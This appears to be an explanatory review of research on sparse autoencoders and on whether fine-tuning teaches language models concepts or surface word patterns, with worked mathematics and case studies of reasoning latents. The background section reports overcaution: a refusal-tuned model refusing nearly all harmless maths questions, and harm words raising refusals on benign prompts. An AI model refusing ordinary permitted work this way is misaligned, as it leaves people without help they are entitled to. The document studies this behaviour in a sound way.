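# Sparse autoencoders as a test of what fine-tuning teaches a language model: concepts or surface patterns

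## Background: activations, sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning

To fine-tune a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, a developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples picked to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of active components, many of which people can name. Researchers use SAEs to study fine-tuning because a model's answers are often not enough to tell what the training taught it.

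A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests can fine-tune it on examples of such requests, each paired with a refusal. Afterwards, the model will not explain how to build a bomb. It may now represent harm, meaning that something inside it tracks whether a request would hurt someone, however the request is worded. Or it may have learned to react to "bomb" and a few hundred words like it. Both kinds of model would get the same score on an ordinary safety test, where the harmful requests contain harmful words.

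In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a variant of Llama 3 that rarely refuses and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. On three sets of harmful requests, the model's compliance rate fell from 80% or more to under 2%. But the tuned model also refused about 96% of the questions in GSM-8k, a collection of school maths problems, none of which it had refused before. They attribute this to harmless wording in the harmful requests, such as "Can you help me", which training also ties to refusal. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests, made by removing the harmful content from the harmful ones, refusals on the maths problems dropped to 1%, while compliance with harmful requests rose to between 2% and 8%.

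Trying some maths was enough in that case, but other cues are harder to guess. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended an unrelated harm word to prompts that eight models had otherwise answered, and refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. A model could represent harm and still overreact to words, so neither result shows that these models lack a representation of harm. Counting refusals does not measure how much a model relies on such a representation and how much it reacts to the words.

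### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, which is why *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, has 26 layers and 2,304 entries per activation.

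A single entry in an activation vector rarely means anything by itself. Researchers usually assume that a feature, a property of the input or planned output that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the best-known example, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". If features are directions, an activation is a weighted sum of them, and a later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction (the sum of the products of matching entries).

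*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a direction in one multilingual model that separates harmful from harmless requests, most clearly in the middle layers. It compared this direction with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, which is largest in the late layers. The two were almost at right angles at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Detecting harm and writing the refusal were separate in that model, so fine-tuning could presumably change one without changing the other.

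### Superposition

A space with 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Space them evenly around a circle:

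$$f_1=(1,\ 0),\quad f_2=(-0.5,\ 0.87),\quad f_3=(-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. The activation is then (1, 0), and reading each feature by taking the dot product with its direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference. They are harmless here because the network can set negative numbers to zero. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. If all three are present, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

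Superposition therefore helps only if features seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive dot product (about 0.31), so each feature causes weak false readings of its neighbours, which the networks learned to remove with a small negative offset. High-dimensional spaces have much more room than the plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it very unclear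 how much of this carries over to real networks, and superposition in full-size language models is still a contested hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, looking at individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer) will be misleading. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover the underlying directions instead. They run a large amount of text through the language model with its weights frozen, record the activations at one place in the model, and train the SAE to reconstruct them.

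The encoder comes first. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z$ is the sparse code. It is much longer than $x$, and nearly all its entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, which fires when its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

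Here $d_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full set of latents is called the dictionary. The reconstruction error, $x-\hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a dictionary of typical size, with 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma 2 2B.

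Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$. The sum is a substitute for the number of latents that fire, because a count does not change smoothly and so provides no useful gradient for training.

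It is an imperfect one. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature at strength $a$, and one latent points exactly along it with a decoder vector of length 1. The loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. The latent comes out too weak every time, and if the feature's strength is below $\lambda/2$ the latent does not fire at all. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it also distorts crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. (The decoder vectors need a fixed length for a related reason: otherwise training could make them long and the latents tiny, and the penalty would all but vanish.)

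The triangle also shows that a sparse autoencoder can learn a latent that matches no feature of the model, because training rewards economical codes. When the first two features occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. A dictionary with only the three true directions needs two latents to rebuild it, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a dictionary with an extra latent for the combination needs only that one, with a penalty of $\lambda$. If the pair is common, training favours the extra latent, even though the example was built without such a feature.

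Two later designs drop the L1 penalty. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly and removes the pressure to shrink their values. But a token that carries little information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary between tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n\times k$ largest values in the whole batch. In their tests, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80.

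Sharing one limit on active latents across a batch would make a token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch. After training, BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches, and zeroes everything below it. At equal sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both models that Bussmann and colleagues tried, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They did not directly test whether people find its latents easier to interpret.

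### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the number of latents that fire on a token, averaged over many tokens. Values from about 20 to a few hundred are common. Explained variance measures how good the rebuilt activations are:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

A dictionary scores 0 if it does no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. This score is only meaningful alongside the number of latents that fire, because allowing more to fire makes rebuilding easier.

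Neither measures meaning, so researchers use automated interpretability scores for that. A language model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a short description of what they share, and then uses the description to predict how the latent will respond to new passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation values. One latent, described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict its activations. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for SAEs, the language model only has to identify which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

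These scores have a weakness that matters a good deal for telling concepts from wordings. Gao and colleagues recount the case of a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" is wrong, yet it earns a high score, because it covers every case where the feature fires and the test hardly punishes it for covering too much. A description like "harmful requests" could get a good score in the same way for a latent that responds to only a handful of phrases. (There are broader doubts about whether high scores show that a dictionary has found anything real.)

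### From toy networks to GPT-4

The idea of describing data as sparse sums from a learned dictionary goes back to work on vision in the 1990s. Its use on language models grew quickly from autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models. In October, Bricken and colleagues published a detailed study of a one-layer model, breaking 512 neurons down into 4,096 latents. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest had 34 million latents, though by Gao and colleagues' account only about 12 million were still in use by the end of training. A month later, Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, only 7% of which fell out of use.

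### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. The same text then produces different activations, so a researcher can give one prompt to the base model (before fine-tuning) and the tuned model (after it) and compare their activations token by token.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them, written as the product of two thin matrices. Chat-tuning uses example conversations to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers as an assistant. Narrow fine-tuning uses a small dataset about one subject or one behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These labels overlap, because a chat-tuning run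 may be full or low-rank and often includes reinforcement learning.

Model diffing is the study of what changes inside a model during fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that comparing the base and fine-tuned models should be easier than explaining one model from scratch, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and so should have limited effects. Earlier studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes abilities the base model already has, but Minder and colleagues consider the evidence for this inconclusive.

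### Steering, ablation and KL divergence

A latent that fires at the right moments might still have no influence on what the model does. Researchers test for influence by changing the activation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Ablation removes a direction, for instance by subtracting $z_j d_j$, the latent's own contribution. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes. This lowered the score of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's".

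The size of such an effect needs a measure. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and steering makes it 50–50. The divergence of the steered output $Q$ from the original $P$ is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.51, so the order matters. We can also apply this measure to a whole dictionary by replacing the activation with its rebuilt version and measuring how much the output changes.

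KL divergence also allows fairer controls. Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its behavior, so a steering effect means little unless it is compared with the effect of a random change. Zhang and colleagues found a direction that raises refusals when added and lowers them when subtracted, in all eight of their models. They compared it with random directions, scaled up to change the output on harmless prompts by the same KL divergence, and the random directions affected refusals less. They had derived their direction from the difference between requests ending in words like "bomb" and the same requests ending in words like "garden". The comparison is therefore good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents harm or words that sound harmful.

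## What separates a concept feature from a surface cue

Steering can show that a direction influences refusals, as Zhang and colleagues did with harm words, and still leave open what the direction represents. Anyone who wants to say that fine-tuning taught a model a concept has to establish more than influence. Suppose an SAE trained on the tuned model has a latent that fires on harmful requests, and nobody can find its counterpart in the base model. Getting from there to a newly learned concept of harm takes four premises:

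1. The latent follows a concept (harm) and not a surface cue (a word like "bomb").
2. Fine-tuning added it.
3. The latent is a sound unit of analysis. It matches one thing in the model, and is not a fragment or a blend that this particular dictionary happened to produce.
4. The model uses it, so changing the latent changes the output.

Fine-tuning installed a concept if four conditions hold: the latent responds to more than a list of words, its direction was absent from the base model, it stays whole in a larger dictionary, and later layers use it. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a larger dictionary may split a latent that meets the other three conditions into "weapons", "poisons" and a dozen others.

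If the comparison turns up no new latent, the model may still have learned more than surface patterns. Fine-tuning may have connected a concept that the base model already had to a new behaviour. For example, a model that represented harm before the training, and refuses because of that representation afterwards, could handle new wordings without any new latent. The dictionary may also have missed a new feature or split it across many latents. A new latent isn't proof of a concept either, because surface learning can produce one, for instance for a stock phrase that the base model did not represent.

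### Three criteria

Reading the passages on which a latent fires is often not enough to tell whether it tracks a concept or a surface cue, because the two usually appear together. If nearly every text with careful reasoning contains "wait" or "therefore", and few other texts do, then a latent for reasoning and a latent for those words will fire on the same passages. More passages of the same kind won't separate them. Separating them requires some texts that contain only the cue and others that contain only the concept.

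Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, built a definition around those two cases. They count a latent as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- Specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- No firing on cues alone: it does not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "let us consider".
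- Stability under paraphrase: it keeps firing when the vocabulary, tone and style change but the logical content does not.

The same definition works for concepts other than reasoning. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) similarly requires a feature to be stable under paraphrase and sensitive to changes of meaning. Stability alone is not enough. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for latents that were active in at least four of six languages just before the model gave its answer. Several of the most consistent ones were stable only because translation preserved the full stops and colons they fired on, at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

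### Latents that looked like reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and several groups have reported latents for the reasoning itself. *Under the hood of a reasoning model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists latents for behaviours such as backtracking in DeepSeek-R1, a large open model. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two small models maths problems with and without a prompt to work step by step. Copying a few latents from the step-by-step runs into the runs without the prompt could make the answer more likely.

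The most detailed claim comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which first circulated in March 2025. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned to reason like R1. Their starting point was vocabulary. They compared R1's working with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that mark R1's style, in the vein of "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". Then they scored each of the 65,536 latents in their SAE:

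$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i^{\,\text{near}}\,H_i^{\,\alpha} - p_i^{\,\text{far}}$$

Here $p_i^{\,\text{near}}$ is latent $i$'s share of all latent activation in a window around the ten words (two tokens before to three after), and $p_i^{\,\text{far}}$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the latent responds evenly to all ten words. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.7. They read through the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46, which they describe as latents for uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

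Steering was one of their two further kinds of evidence. Amplifying one latent raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the model solved just four more. This was also the best result from ten latents, nine of which they had selected for doing well on another maths test. Of all 46 latents, nine raised the score on that other test by at least half a point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points.

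Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the 46 latents were new in the reasoning model. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then retrained it in stages, checking at each stage whether any latent pointed in nearly the same direction as one of the 46 (a cosine of at least 0.7). They found none of the 46 with either model on ordinary text. On R1's working, they found 4% with the base model and 60% or 51% with the reasoning model, depending on the order of the stages.

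The 4% is some evidence that the latents register more than the presence of "perhaps" in the text, because the base model read the same words and should otherwise have had them too. However, a latent could also track that the model is about to write "perhaps", which the reasoning model does far more often. Such a latent would be new without being a concept of uncertainty. The last stage used the same model and the same kind of text in which Galichin and colleagues had first found the 46 latents, so ideally it would have recovered all of them. It recovered at most 60%, probably because they retrained an old SAE instead of starting afresh. A comparison that can miss that many known latents is weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing.

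### Why sparsity might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues suspected that many such latents follow wording, and they offer a mathematical reason to expect it. Their model splits an activation from a piece of reasoning into two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue that always lies along the same direction $v_1$, with strength $a$. The second part, with strength $b$, is everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and how the steps are divided. Its random vector $g$ spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is ideal, with one latent for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles. The code minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$.

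Because the directions are at right angles, the problem falls apart into $k$ separate ones, each with the same solution as in ordinary shrinkage: reduce the strength by $\lambda/2$, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varying part loses it in every direction, and has only a little strength in each. The theorem puts a ceiling on the energy (squared length) that survives in the latents for the varying part:

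$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k}\rVert^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a=b=1$, a penalty of $\lambda=0.5$ and 100 varying directions, the cue and the varying part start with equal energy. The cue's latent is $1-0.25=0.75$, so it keeps $0.75^2$, or about 56%, of its energy. In each of the 100 other directions, the typical strength is 0.1, well under the cut-off of 0.25, and on average only about one direction in 80 exceeds it. Here $u=2.5$, so by the theorem the varying part keeps at most 1.4% of its energy, and the exact formula in the proof gives 0.24%. The SAE discards nearly all of the varying part, even though its dictionary contains every direction needed to rebuild it.

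TopK, which has no L1 penalty, behaves similarly. It keeps the cue at full strength if the cue is among the $K$ largest entries, and it keeps at most a fraction on the order of $K\log k/k$ of the varying part. Ma and colleagues distinguish this behavior from feature absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the theorem's setup, reasoning has no direction of its own. If all reasoning also shared a second direction with strength 1, the SAE would keep 56% of that as well. The number of varying directions matters too. With four instead of 100, the exact formula gives about 42%. So the theorem describes what an SAE would do if a language model represented reasoning as diffuse variation, and whether models do that needs to be tested empirically. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as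 motivation for their experiments, which seems right.

### Putting the cue where the concept is not

The experiments used 22 configurations. The 14 main ones cover three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each layer was tested on two collections of written-out reasoning, one for 1,000 hard maths problems (s1K) and one for a more general set of questions (General Inquiry). The DeepSeek experiments used Galichin and colleagues' own SAE. The other eight configurations add three more models and two other ways of ranking latents.

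In each configuration, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between a latent's averages on the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and normally kept the top 100. These latents do separate the two kinds of text, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, where 0.8 counts as a large effect.

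The researchers then tested each latent by token injection. They found the words and short sequences that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted some into ordinary text, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight methods, including adding the tokens at the front, scattering them, and swapping them for existing words, and classified each latent by the largest effect. The table gives the number of latents in each class, out of 100.

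| Effect of injected tokens | Cohen's d | Range over the 14 main configurations | DeepSeek model, s1K | DeepSeek model, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66 | 46 | 25 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 | 12 | 14 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 | 19 | 20 |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 | 23 | 41 |

The main result is that between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to injected tokens, depending on the configuration (each total is the sum of the first three rows). For the DeepSeek model, the totals are 77% and 59%. Counting only medium and large effects lowers the range to between 29% and 75%. In two older Gemma 2 models, the total was as low as 43%, and only 8% to 20% of the latents showed a medium or large effect.

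A latent can respond significantly to injected cue words and still respond less than it does to real reasoning text. For one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, injecting the words into ordinary text raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. Injection therefore closed only about a third of the gap in medians, and the averages nearly match because of some very large values. Many of these latents plainly fire on cues alone, but the results don't show that the injected words account for everything they respond to.

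The selection method also favours surface cues. Sixty-four tokens is around 50 words, which is enough for a phrase like "Okay, so I need to find" but not for much of a derivation. Ranking latents by their single highest activation in a text puts those that spike on one token ahead of those that stay moderately active through an argument.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

A latent that ignores injected tokens might still respond to a turn of phrase. To check for this, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the remaining latents from each configuration, 248 in total from the main configurations, and gave Gemini 3 Pro passages that activated each one. Gemini guessed what the latent detects and then wrote two kinds of test text. Texts that fit the guess but contained no reasoning succeeded if the latent reached half of its highest activation on real reasoning. Paraphrases of the reasoning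 passages succeeded if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each had succeeded.

None of the 248 latents passed. Gemini also gave the verdicts and marked 236 of them as high-confidence. The share of high-confidence verdicts was lowest for the DeepSeek model on the maths problems, at 14 of 20. Another 117 latents from the three additional models failed too.

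One latent in the smaller Gemma 3 model failed to qualify as a concept feature. It fired on the start of a worked solution to a problem about how many stickers Jane has left after giving four away. It also fired strongly on an invented report by someone who had "thoroughly inspected the storage tanks", but not on a version of the sticker problem that explains the subtraction without "I" or "first". Gemini concluded, convincingly, that the latent detects first-person accounts full of words like "effectively" and "thoroughly".

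Other tests of the same latent are less convincing. In one of its top passages, the writer describes considering the state of AI research to decide how to answer a question. The "paraphrase" states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. It leaves out the deliberation, so a latent for reasoning should not fire on it. The protocol had no check for this, because it counted any rewrite with a low enough activation.

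Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning. A subset of its latents separated the "good reasoning" cleanly from the bad, but they had chosen that subset because it separated the two. A simple classifier, given only which words and phrases occurred in the text, ranked a good answer above a bad one about 75% of the time on held-out answers (chance is 50%). Length, a properly closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer were enough for 70%. The latents were mostly detecting finished answers. The SAE was small and briefly trained, but the control is worth copying, because a latent that separates two sets of texts is not yet evidence of a concept if their words alone also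 separate them.

### Whether steering settles it

Ma and colleagues also amplified each of the top three latents in one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model. The AIME score was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the score fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe these results as "minimal changes or degradations", but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so that intervention evidently disrupted the model. The experiment covered only three latents and one steering strength, so it provides little evidence about reasoning.

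Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They first selected latents that raise the probability of keywords for a given reasoning strategy, then ranked them by how well they controlled the model. They report over 15% better control than existing methods, and an accuracy gain of seven percentage points from steering models off mistaken paths. Latents picked by their link to words can therefore steer a model effectively. The result also fits Ma and colleagues' account, because a latent that makes a model write "wait" may set off useful rechecking that the model could already do, without representing rechecking itself. Steering tests whether the model uses a latent, but reveals much less about whether the latent follows a concept.

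Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and other researchers still rely on their claim. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) cites it as "direct evidence" that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms. Ma and colleagues did not refute the claim outright, because they did not specifically retest the 46 latents. They used the same SAE but ranked its latents by Cohen's d on short texts instead of by ReasonScore. The 46 came from a search around ten words, so many of them would probably fail a retest.

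### Whether the definition is too strict

People also recognise reasoning partly by its phrasing. A reader who skims a page and sees "suppose", "but then" and "therefore" will assume it contains an argument. Nonsense in the same style can fool that reader, but we wouldn't conclude that they lack the concept of reasoning. Under Ma and colleagues' rules, a latent is disqualified as a reasoning feature if it activates on three texts that only imitate reasoning and misses three paraphrases of real reasoning, however many other texts it gets right. They acknowledge that reasoning and its typical language are coupled, and that they haven't ruled out latents that respond to both.

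SAEs do find some latents that follow meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences whose paraphrases native speakers had checked. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in script, language and wording, yet the latents active on both made up 39% of those active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) reports a related result for Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The same sentence in the two scripts has no tokens in common but still activates largely the same latents.

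Karne then took latents that had fired on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". Depending on the layer, these latents failed to fire on 7% to 15% of the English paraphrases and 21% to 30% of the Serbian ones. In the deepest labeled layer, they failed to fire in 26% of cases in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic, though only the letters differ. These latents respond to meaning, but they also depend to some degree on how it is written.

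Such latents could well fail Ma and colleagues' test, in which Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases and needed three misses. At a miss rate of 7%, 50 ordinary paraphrases would produce three or four. But Gemini typically needed only two rounds, or ten paraphrases, where a 7% rate would produce less than one miss. The two studies define a miss differently, so the comparison is rough, but the supposed reasoning latents look much more fragile than Karne's, unless Gemini is very good at finding weak spots. Running the same search on the "Olympic athletes" latent would help decide between these explanations, but Ma and colleagues report no such control. Measuring how far a latent's activation drops when the concept is removed and the cue kept, and the reverse, would also be more informative than a single pass or fail.

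A model may also represent reasoning with many latents together, none of which would pass the test alone. Ma and colleagues do not rule this out, and the diffuse variation in their theorem would be an example. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes a whole step of reasoning, given the steps before it, instead of a single token.

Reasoning may be an unusually hard case because a model does it over hundreds of tokens, whereas a single sentence can be about athletes or about hurting someone. The failure of 248 reasoning latents is therefore weak evidence about a latent for harm. But it does show that a latent can separate two sets of texts very well and still respond to the wording rather than the concept. A claim about a harm latent needs the same two tests, one with the cue removed and one with the concept removed.

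### New or reused, concept or cue

A latent may follow a concept or a surface cue, and fine-tuning may have added either kind or found it already in the base model. There is evidence, for example, that training a model to reason makes use of a backtracking direction that the base model already had. Similarly, the base model in Xue and colleagues' experiment presumably tracked the phrase "Can you help me" before refusal training tied it to refusing.

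The best candidates for new latents that encode concepts come from Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They trained a crosscoder on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and picked out the 50 latents that most raise the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lower it. The crosscoder classified some of these latents as belonging only to the tuned model, though they warn that this classification is imperfect. When they amplified latents that raise "wait", the output often collapsed into "wait wait wait". Their best guess is that those latents contribute to the word and perhaps nothing more. Among the latents that lower it, one made the model go back and start the problem again, and another made it express uncertainty repeatedly. Those two look more like concepts, but most of the evidence comes from steering on a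 single maths problem and nobody has tested them on paraphrases, so they are still only candidates for the top left cell of the grid.

| | Concept | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | A latent, present only after reasoning training, that makes the model restart its working (candidate) | A latent, present only after reasoning training, that does little except produce the word "wait" |
| **Reused** | A direction for backtracking that the base model already had and reasoning training puts to use | The phrase "Can you help me", which refusal training ties to refusing |

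## New, reused and redirected representations

If a latent for harmful requests seems to have no counterpart in the base model, the tuned model may have learned to detect harm, or both models may detect it equally well but store the result along different directions. Fine-tuning added a concept only in the first case, so "new" needs a definition that distinguishes the two.

### Six kinds of change

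If features are directions, the activation for a token in a text $t$ is a sum:

$$x(t)=c+\sum_i s_i\,f_i(t)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(t)$ is how strongly the feature is present in the text. The scale $s_i$ sets how heavily the model weights the feature, and $c$ is the same for every text. A later layer reads the feature along a readout vector $r_i$. Fine-tuning can add a term to this sum or change any of the five quantities.

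| Change | In the formula | Running the same text through both models shows | Is "installed a concept" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | An extra term | A component on some texts that the base model lacks | Yes, if the new term follows a meaning |
| Rotation | $\phi_i$ | The same texts activate the feature, along another direction | No |
| Scaling | $s_i$ | The old direction, stronger or weaker by the same factor everywhere | No, unless the feature was almost absent before |
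| New contexts | $f_i(t)$ | The old direction on texts where it used to be absent | Sometimes |
| New readout | $r_i$ | No difference at this layer, but different later layers and output | No, though the concept has a new use |
| Constant offset | $c$ | The same difference on every token, even in unrelated text | No |

We can call a direction new if no old direction is close to it and only a long sum of old directions would reproduce it. We can't require that it be impossible to build from old directions, because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can usually build any vector if enough latents fire. A direction that meets this definition may still represent an old concept, because fine-tuning may have rotated the concept's original direction. To rule that out, a researcher has to check whether the base model had some other direction that was active on the same texts.

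An existing feature that fires in new contexts after fine-tuning is the hardest case to judge. Suppose a feature for danger fires on poison warnings in the base model, and after fine-tuning it also fires on requests for poison. The model may now apply an old concept more widely, which is a conceptual gain. Or training may have tied the feature to the word "poison". Telling these apart requires testing the feature on requests for poison that don't use the word.

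A change in how later layers use a representation does not show up in the layer under study. A researcher can detect it by adding the same direction to both models' activations and comparing their responses.

### An old procedure with more parts

Some early evidence for reuse came from work without SAEs. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B short texts that place objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and asked what one box contained. The base model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

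The researchers traced the base model's ability to 72 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads work out the position of the right box in the list, others pass that position on, and the rest use it to fetch the object. When the researchers kept these 72 heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the base model scored 66% and the two arithmetic models scored 72% to 73%, nearly nine tenths of the arithmetic models' full score. When they kept 72 randomly chosen heads instead, scores were about zero.

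They also copied the output of the fetching heads from each arithmetic model into the base model, with both models running on the same text. The base model's accuracy rose to the arithmetic models' level. This would not have worked if fine-tuning had rotated the relevant directions very far, so the base and arithmetic models must encode the objects in much the same way.

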